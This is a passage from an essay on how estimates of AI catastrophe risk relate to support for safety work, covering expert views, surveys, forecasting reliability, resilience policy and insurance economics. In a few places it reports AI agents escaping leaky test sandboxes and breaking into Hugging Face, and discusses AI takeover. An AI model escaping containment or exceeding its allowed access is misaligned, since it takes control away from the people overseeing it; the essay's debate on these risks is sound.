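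Gowers also admits that his earlier lack of concern came from not reading about the subject. He feared that reading about it would burden him with moral responsibilities, and he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. His main argument in early 2025 was that an AI could only want to kill us if it had wants, and it might not have any. He now thinks his old arguments are among the first that occur to everyone and already have standard rejoinders. A low estimate is a poor guide to action if the person making it hasn't looked into the subject, and looking takes little effort. Joining an advisory panel also takes fairly little effort, and it makes sense for someone who would still be unsure whether to support a treaty.

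### A 1% chance of what?

In January 2026, the philosopher Richard Chappell published a short argument that tries to justify safety work from very modest premises. He argues that nothing in principle stops humanity from building superintelligence, so it is a matter of time. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He also holds that society should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. In his view, a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is easily credible enough to warrant urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

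The 1% here is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. Someone who gives 1% to its arrival and 5% to disaster if it arrives has a p(doom) of 0.05% for the decade, and can accept every step of the argument. A person who also gives 1% to its arrival but is 99.9% sure that humanity would survive has a p(doom) of 0.001%, and can reject the argument because they are confident of surviving. The argument therefore works for many people with low estimates, but not for those whose estimate is low because they expect superintelligence to be safe.

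A critic in the online discussion that followed thought 1% was much too high for any one decade, pointing out that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer took another century. Someone replied that you can be 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still put the chance above 1%. Another participant started from a 25% chance within a hundred years, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, cut that to a fifth for caution, and still thought the remaining 0.5% was worth worrying about. The critic also saw little evidence of progress toward general intelligence, which is hard to accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes, among other examples, that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade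 before forecasters expected.

The critic's better reply was that AI risk is no longer neglected, which matters even if the 1% is right. Large companies, universities and some governments now work on it, with a great deal of money. Under the break-even rule, the next dollar may therefore reduce the risk by less, because others may already have paid for the cheapest reductions. Chappell's principle also says only that society should not *neglect* such a risk, and a society that already takes it seriously could satisfy that principle without doing more. Anyone calling for *more* work must therefore also claim that the present effort is too small or badly aimed, as Coxon did about the AI companies when he resigned.

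The critic added that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. That argument has been less convincing since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers can study how those agents escaped, and lessons about containing them may apply to stronger systems, though nobody can be sure how many will.

Another participant objected that such estimates are unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, a person who said 2% and a person who said 1 in 50,000 can both feel vindicated, because both thought that outcome very likely. The objection is correct, and it applies as much to near-zero estimates as to high ones.

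### Barak, Marcus and LeCun

Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* to reassure young people frightened about AI. He thinks the most likely outcome is that life improves as much as it has since pre-industrial times. But he wants companies and societies to worry about doom as long as its probability is "bounded away from 0", and he asks readers to hold governments and companies, "including my own", to the task of preparing for the worst. His reasons are that nobody has solved alignment yet and that he could be wrong to be optimistic that they will.

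Barak, by contrast, advises individuals to mostly stop worrying, as long as the chance of doom is bounded away from 1. A commenter objected that people avoid smoking and wear seat belts because of dangers with a probability well below 50%. Barak replied that seat belts fit his advice because drivers have some control over the danger. He is distinguishing between people who can change the probability and people who can't. Someone who can't reduce the risk gains nothing by dwelling on it, whether it is 0.01% or 30%.

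He gave no p(doom), and after complaints about his title he added a note on January 1, 2026 saying that he was not guaranteeing anything. "Most likely" could mean 60% or 99%, so his example shows that an optimist can call for preparation, but not that someone with a near-zero estimate can. His condition is also weaker than the break-even rule, because a probability above zero can still be too low to meet that rule.

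Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, is much more definite. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells the CNN host, who had just interviewed Coxon, not to worry about extinction by 2030. His main objection is that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would have to kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone from Coxon's camp explain convincingly how it would do that.

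Marcus expects AI to do serious harm short of extinction. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his prediction in October that AI will lead to deaths, and his view that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks are not enough. In 2023, according to TerraDaily, he had already asked a Senate hearing for a national or international agency to govern AI. His case for regulation rests on harms other than extinction, so a lower p(doom) wouldn't weaken it.

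Marcus accuses the people he calls doomers of making things worse. He thinks a decade of their warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because each new alarm prompts venture capitalists to "toss in billions more". This is plausible because a warning that a product might overpower humanity is also a claim that the product is powerful. But investors have other reasons to buy into fast-growing companies, and Marcus doesn't separate the effects. LeCun, who agrees with him about extinction, believes the opposite about the warnings. He told *Fortune* that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be right if the warnings attract investors but put off the public.

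Marcus also says that the safety work these donors have funded, possibly with close to a billion dollars, has not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. His claim is about how much the work reduces the risk. If he is right and another billion dollars would do no better, even Hubinger's 10% estimate would not justify spending it the same way.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes his view that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This gives only an upper limit. If a reader thinks the chance of nuclear holocaust this century is 1%, "a lot less" could be 0.1% or 0.0001%. The comparison is also a weak argument against preparing, since governments work hard to avoid nuclear war.

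*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%, in a list that runs up to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2023 post by LeCun for a figure of less than 1%. The second upper limit is a hundred times the first, and that difference is enough to change the answer for many of the measures above.

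LeCun is a less clear example of someone who wants more safety work. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called the rogue-agent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (the sealed environments for testing AI). He clearly wants better engineering, as Huang does, but he also thinks that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his figure under a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". LeCun didn't choose that label, but it fits. If his confidence rests on engineers preventing such failures, his estimate is conditional on that work, and the chance of catastrophe without it is higher.

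### How common low estimates are among experts

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now three years old. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. Their mean estimates of the risk ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, depending on the wording. A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled the means well above the medians of 5% and 10%.

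Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The tournament also included subject experts. Across all participants, seven people answered exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

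| Who answered | When | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
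| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |

The Metaculus figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)*. The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential risk and had agreed to share their answers, so most of them already believed the danger was serious. Their question also covered risks other than AI and outcomes other than extinction, and one of them put extinction alone below 10%. The difference in wording therefore explains part of the gap between 25% and 0.38%, but probably not most of it.

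Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates who saw example odds for other rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those who didn't. Specialists' estimates may vary less, but a difference that large is a reason to treat any single near-zero figure as very approximate.

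The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to divide their probability among different severities of harm in the next five years, under each of two scenarios. Unlike a single p(doom), an answer in that form can show that someone expects serious accidents but gives extinction a near-zero probability.

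### Do the same people hold both views?

None of these surveys reports how respondents' probabilities of catastrophe relate to their views on how much safety work to do. Some of the published totals still give a minimum for how many people both give low estimates and want more safety work, because two large enough groups within the same population must overlap.

In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it then did. Assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 42.2% gave them less. If the answers are representative, at least 12% of researchers gave a chance below 5% and wanted more safety research. That share would be about 30% if the two answers were unrelated. These figures don't show how many people with near-zero estimates wanted more safety research.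 The question also defined safety research broadly, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret, which people may want for everyday reasons.

The share wanting more safety research rose slightly between 2022 and 2023, even though the mean estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in favor of giving safety a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016, though a change in definitions may explain some of that rise.

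The researchers were much less keen on slowing AI progress. Only 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. At least 35% must therefore have wanted more safety research without wanting a slowdown. This fits the break-even rule, since research requires giving up far less than delay does.

Field's survey comes closest to linking beliefs with policy views. He emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, mostly academics, with a few AI safety researchers. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. This is direct evidence of something like the combination, but someone can think the risks are overstated without thinking they are near zero. For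 example, a person who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing 20% would agree that it is overstated.

Field also found that people's beliefs about risk were related to when they wanted to build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Those who said "soon" tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, while those who said "never" mostly disagreed. He also found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts were less concerned, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism. Gowers's account of himself fits this explanation. But the correlation between knowing one central concept and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the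 vocabulary.

Before the event, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% did both. However, the group below 40% could include people who put the risk at 30%, which is not close to zero.

The February survey of safety leaders shows that people with high estimates don't always call for more spending either. The leaders' median estimate was 25%, yet they leaned slightly toward fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, averaging −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. They favored more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, averaging +0.78. Respondents who expected general AI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned toward less. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one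 cause means less for another, while others may have wanted every budget to grow.

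## Preparing without a probability: Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should stop using these estimates because nobody has a sound method for producing them. They still want governments to prepare for harm from AI. If they are right, someone with a near-zero estimate can defend preparation without defending the estimate.

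Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe, but not to companies or private citizens using them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that in a liberal democracy this justification shouldn't rest on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would impose a real sacrifice on the people who benefit from such models, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% estimate of the risk is a poor reason to give them.

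### Three ways to justify a probability

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. A car insurer, for example, uses the accident records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

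A tested theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to rely on. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Physics supports similar estimates for asteroid impacts. For AI, several researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the result would not show whether people could control such a system.

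That leaves forecasters' judgement. In the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ranged from almost zero to 1%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with a financial incentive to succeed, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They conclude that the numbers measure how much each group worries.

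This is a strong case against trusting any single figure but a weaker one against using the range, because a measure worth taking at 0.25% is also worth taking at 12%.

### Why a good track record doesn't help much

If no catastrophe happens, that outcome barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 0.1% from one who said 1%. An observer who started out evenly divided between them should end up only 50.2% confident in the first. The outcome therefore adds little to the track record that forecasters sometimes cite when asking for trust.

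Forecasters' answers to other questions don't easily show who is better at estimating rare risks either. Logarithmic scoring gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% beats one who said 1% by about 0.009. Saying 70% instead of 60% for an ordinary event that does happen adds 0.154, which is 17 times as much. A forecaster who is slightly better at predicting elections can therefore outscore one who is much better at estimating the risk of disasters.

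Narayanan and Kapoor show how severe this problem is with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They differ on only one question in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. If the floor is ε, the average gap between their logarithmic scores is on the order of ε². The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or about a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

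They conclude from this that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. That goes too far, because an evaluator could look only at the forecasts of rare events. Among 500 independent events that each have a 1% chance, about five should happen. If the true chance is 0.1%, probably none will. A few hundred resolved forecasts would usually be enough to tell 1% from 0.1%, though telling 0.01% from one in a million would take many thousands. The bigger obstacle is that skill at forecasting other rare events, such as dam failures, may not carry over to AI.

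Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score can also raise estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Under this score, an unsure forecaster does best on average by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. If those are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, all equally likely, the mean is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value. The mean is the right figure to put into the break-even rule, even though it looks inflated, because expected loss depends on it.

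Narayanan and Kapoor pay less attention to why risk estimates might be too low than to why they might be too high, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Price puts it on those who want to dismiss a risk. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Price wants people to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking what would justify coercing them.

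### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade drew wider attention to the same complaint in September 2026. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. Her article also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030 rather than a decade away, which shows how carelessly people repeat these figures.

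Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when the head of a research team says 10%, most people assume the number is based on expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has anything comparable for extinction by AI. Gold thinks AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

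Describing the risk in words would be more honest about the evidence, but words are vaguer than numbers and can hide disagreements. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism somewhere near 0.015%.

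In *The contagion of fear*, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) writes about the duties of experts. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends falsely announced to a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. People panicked, switched off their computers and lost work in the week before finals, and some refused to believe the students when they admitted the prank. Cantrill thinks technologists who talk of extinction are abusing the same kind of trust, and he demands extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. On the risk itself, he argues that engineering requires physical action as well as intelligence, and that robots can't yet do what the extinction stories require.

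Cantrill's standard of evidence is sensible for deciding what to believe, but preparing for a catastrophe doesn't require believing it will happen. A dam's owner can repair the spillway while expecting the dam to hold. Cantrill's point about robots is more useful for deciding how much to prepare, because it gives a reason to think the probability is low.

Hinton agrees with the critics that the numbers are unreliable, and has called his own estimate of 10% to 20% a "wild guess". According to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable figure for extinction but that nobody knew how to estimate it. He also dismissed 1% as silly, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

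The following month he told the *Guardian* that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports him saying that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. But the comparison works only because the chance is as high as 10%, since people get into cars every day knowing there is a much smaller chance of a crash.

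### What they would do instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with very large effects that take decades to arrive and people in control throughout. They don't assign this view a probability, and they admit that they may be wrong. They therefore recommend policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be false.

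Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which they define to include measures that make a shock less likely to cause harm and measures that limit the harm, so some of it overlaps with prevention. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, adds detail on cyberattacks and biological attacks.

| Harm | Measures they favor |
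|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies | Test attacks using AI, rewards for people who report flaws, AI tools for defenders |
| Biological attacks | Screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, having trusted experts look for gaps |
| Damage to democratic institutions | Support for a free press and fair labor markets |
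| Dangers nobody has yet identified | Early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, research into how criminals actually use AI |

The biological measures work because an attacker needs more than information. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen must still buy materials, get access to equipment and develop practical skills. Screening can stop the purchase whether the buyer learned the method from AI, a textbook or a colleague.

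Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about cyberattacks on history. When self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, the remedy was better software, faster repairs and payments for reporting flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that adapting to the internet was painful, since 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and they don't expect adapting to AI to go smoothly by default.

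Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands by licensing developers, requiring approval for each release or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nuclear controls can restrict access to enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. A government trying to limit the spread would need increasingly intrusive powers. The restrictions would also leave the market to a few companies, so a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, and a single leak could make the restrictions useless.

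They are more tolerant of milder measures. Voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. In their view, a restriction needs more justification if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, falls on companies other than those directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By that test, a rule on how developers contain their own experiments should be fairly easy to justify. In July 2026, two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had misused a released product, and the company running the tests was responsible.

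People who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI can still accept much of their resilience program. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool deeply wrong, but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenses must not slow down while adversaries get better at attacking.

The program has two weaknesses. The first is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction may need only an order from the president. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is not good at the work resilience requires and has done little of it. The second is that resilience depends on people surviving to recover. Hinton told the *Guardian* that if AI takes over, people will not get a second chance. Hospital cybersecurity would be of little use after a takeover, though it might make one harder.

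In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals are a gamble. Open models and competition between developers would help society cope with normal AI, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That seems reasonable to someone who thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is very unlikely, but a person who puts the chance at 20% would find it reckless.

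### Does every decision imply a probability?

An obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that everyone acts on some probability of catastrophe, even if they don't state it. Suppose a licensing system would cost $50 billion a year and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, about one year's world output. The system would break even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 a year. A government that weighs only these costs and refuses the system is acting as if the chance were lower than that. If it then spends $100 million a year on a program that would remove 1% of the same risk, it is acting as if the chance were above 1 in 10,000.

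The arithmetic is correct, but the reply proves less than it seems to. These decisions imply only a range of probabilities, and the lower limit disappears if the smaller program is worth its cost for other reasons. Screening that stops ordinary bioterrorists is one such program, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favor policies of that kind. Their case against licensing doesn't depend on a low probability either. They think licensing would probably make catastrophe more likely, in which case *f* in the break-even rule is negative and no probability of catastrophe could justify the expense.

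However, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about *f* also needs support. A reader commenting on their 2024 essay asked how they could call forecasts of AI risk hopelessly unreliable and also predict that restrictions would probably increase that risk. The reader was happy to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also help if it is high. Past frequencies can't determine how licensing would affect the risk of extinction, just as they can't determine the risk itself.

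### Minimax regret

Decision theorists have a rule called minimax regret that uses no probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have, given what actually happened. The rule selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose society loses 100 in a catastrophe if it has not prepared and 40 if it has, and preparation costs *c* whether or not the catastrophe comes. If it comes, a society that prepared loses 40 + *c* and one that did not loses 100, so the regret of not preparing is 60 − *c*. If it never comes, the regret of preparing is *c*. Preparing therefore has the smaller worst-case regret when *c* is less than 60 − *c*, or below 30.

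The rule tends to favor cheap measures over drastic ones. In the table, a drastic measure costs 50 and cuts the loss to 10, while a cheap one costs 5 and cuts the loss to 40.

| Choice | Total cost if catastrophe comes | Total cost if it doesn't | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Cheap measure | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Drastic measure | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Cheap here means cheap compared with the loss. If 100 stands for a year's world output, the limit of 30 is $30 trillion, and a measure within that limit could be very drastic. Minimax regret also allows much more spending than most people with near-zero estimates would accept. With these two scenarios, it gives the same answers as treating the catastrophe as a coin toss. Preparation in the first example saves 60 if the catastrophe comes, so under the break-even rule it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds *c*/60,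 which is one half at the limit of 30. Even the cheap measure in the table would need a probability above 8.3% to be worthwhile under that rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a stricter test than this rule. The measures they call "no regret" have to be worth having whatever happens with AI. In the example, the ordinary benefits of preparing would have to cover the whole of *c*. Better security for hospitals could plausibly pass because criminals already attack hospitals. An early warning system for dangers that only advanced AI could create would be less likely to pass, although it is on their list.

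Minimax regret also depends on which scenarios people accept as possible. If an alien invasion were given the same costs of 100 and 40, the rule would justify spending up to 30 on defenses against aliens. The only good reason to exclude the invasion is that it is too unlikely, which is a judgement about probability. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar judgement openly when it bases its argument for keeping the government's options open on "a real possibility" of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Someone whose estimate is exactly zero would exclude the catastrophe, while someone at 0.01% would have to decide whether that counts as a real possibility. Opponents of licensing could also add a scenario in which licensing causes the disaster, and the rule would give it as much weight as any other.

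## Household disaster insurance and the limits of the comparison

People who want to prepare for an unlikely AI catastrophe often compare it to a house fire. Most owners don't expect their house to burn down, yet they insure it, and they don't feel cheated when a year passes without a fire. The economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh made a similar comparison in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), saying that individuals insure against car accidents, sickness, burglary and death, while societies still rely too heavily on luck when the whole species is at risk. The comparison explains why it can be worth spending money to guard against an unlikely loss, but extinction differs from a fire in ways that change what kind of protection money can buy.

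### What a household would pay

Suppose a household has $500,000 in wealth, including a $400,000 house, and a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing the whole house. That chance is probably too high for a typical home, since Leigh puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300 and most fires leave the house standing. At 1 in 500, the expected loss is $800 a year. An insurer must charge more than that to cover its costs, so the household loses money on average by insuring and would not buy insurance if it were neutral to risk.

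A household buys disaster insurance because a dollar is worth more to it when it is poor. Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth to represent how well off the household is. A household is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A common choice of utility function is the natural logarithm of wealth, under which an extra dollar is worth five times as much to a household with $100,000 as to one with $500,000.

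Without insurance, the household's expected utility is

0.998 × ln(500,000) + 0.002 × ln(100,000)

If the household pays a premium π for full cover, its utility is ln(500,000 − π) whether or not the house burns. This equals its expected utility without insurance when π is about $1,607, so that is the most it would pay. At a premium of $1,200, the household is better off and the insurer has an average of $400 a year left after claims for its costs and profit.

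The size of the loss matters as well as the expected loss. Each risk in this table costs the same household an average of $800 a year.

| Loss | Yearly chance | Expected loss | Most the household would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 1 in 500 | $800 | $1,607 |
| $40,000 | 1 in 50 | $800 | $833 |
| $4,000 | 1 in 5 | $800 | $803 |

The household can absorb a $4,000 loss, so it would pay almost nothing beyond the expected loss to insure against it. A household with $5 million could also absorb the loss of a $400,000 house, and would pay only about $834 to insure it.

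Risk aversion makes insurance worth more to a household, but the probability of loss matters just as much as before. If the chance of losing the house were 1 in a million, the expected loss would be 40 cents and the household would be willing to pay 80 cents. In this example, risk aversion roughly halves the break-even probability. That could change the decision for someone whose estimate is just below break-even, but not for someone whose estimate is a thousandth of it.

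The multiplier grows as the potential loss approaches the household's total wealth. If a disaster would leave the household with a single dollar, it would pay about $12,950 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. If a disaster would leave it with nothing, the formula fails because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It implies that the household would give up almost all its wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. No sensible household behaves like that, which is a good reason not to apply the logarithm to total losses.

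### How people treat unlikely losses

In the best-known experiments on which losses people choose to insure against, participants bought more cover against likely small losses than against rare large ones, although a risk-averse person should be keenest to insure against rare, ruinous losses. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, asked people to imagine drawing from urns of 1,000 balls, where a blue ball meant losing points. One urn had a single blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls, with a loss of 4 points. Insurance cost 1 point for every urn, exactly the expected loss.

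The same preference appeared in a more realistic test. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes a computer game in which people ran a farm for five hours, choosing crops, fertilizers and insurance against natural hazards. Their pay depended on how well the farm did.

Later researchers got different results when they changed the questions. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, reports that Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) used sums of money instead of points and found the reverse preference. Loubergé and Outreville (1994) tried two versions of one questionnaire on students in Quebec and Geneva. Students preferred to cover the rare large losses when the risks appeared one at a time in mixed order. When the risks appeared together in order of probability, 40% to 60% of students bought cover for each one.

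Theil's own test used 118 students in Vienna. He dropped the urns, gave the losses in money and described each probability as a number of losses per thousand. In the first round, the premium for every risk was 100, again equal to the expected loss. About 60% chose to insure against a loss of 100,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and only 28% against a loss of 400 with a probability of 1 in 4. The pattern was much the same in later rounds, when he set the premium above or below the expected loss. He concludes that the experiment's design produced the original finding. His results are good evidence that the format matters, though he compared only four groups, which also differed in country and instructions. Even in Vienna, about 40% declined to insure against the largest loss at a price that any risk-averse person should accept.

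Averages can also hide two very different reactions. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and found a similar split, which lasted through 50 rounds. Practice may have taught people little, because a 1% event has only about a 40% chance of happening at least once in 50 independent rounds.

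*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split even when large sums of money were at stake. In its experiment, which used very small probabilities, many people would pay nothing for protection and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague instead of exact, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. If people react to AI in the same way, the uncertainty that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize may make the public more willing to pay for protection, whether or not it should.

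Kunreuther and his colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many didn't know that they could buy disaster insurance, or were wrong about its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid at all, so reliance on the government doesn't explain why they lacked cover. Kunreuther and Slovic concluded that the market failed mainly because consumers weren't interested. Voluntary demand for flood and earthquake cover stayed low in later decades, often even at discounted premiums.

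Ignoring a rare risk can be sensible. Kunreuther and Slovic write that people have a "finite reservoir of concern", and anyone who worried about every remote danger would get nothing else done. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, add that finding out the probability of a rare event takes time or money. If the chance of losing the house in the example were 1 in 50,000, the household would have an expected loss of $8 a year and would value cover at $16. Insurance could therefore make it at most $8 a year better off, which would hardly justify an afternoon of research. A government has much less reason to ignore a risk on these grounds, because it can study the risk once on behalf of millions of people.

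Other reasons for ignoring a risk are mistakes. Kunreuther and Slovic found that people regarded insurance as an investment, so they saw a policy without a claim as wasted money. People also tend to consider one year or one occasion at a time. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. The researchers found in the laboratory that people took the hazard more seriously when they considered a longer period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, similarly argue that drivers neglected seat belts because the chance of injury on any single trip was too low to concern them.

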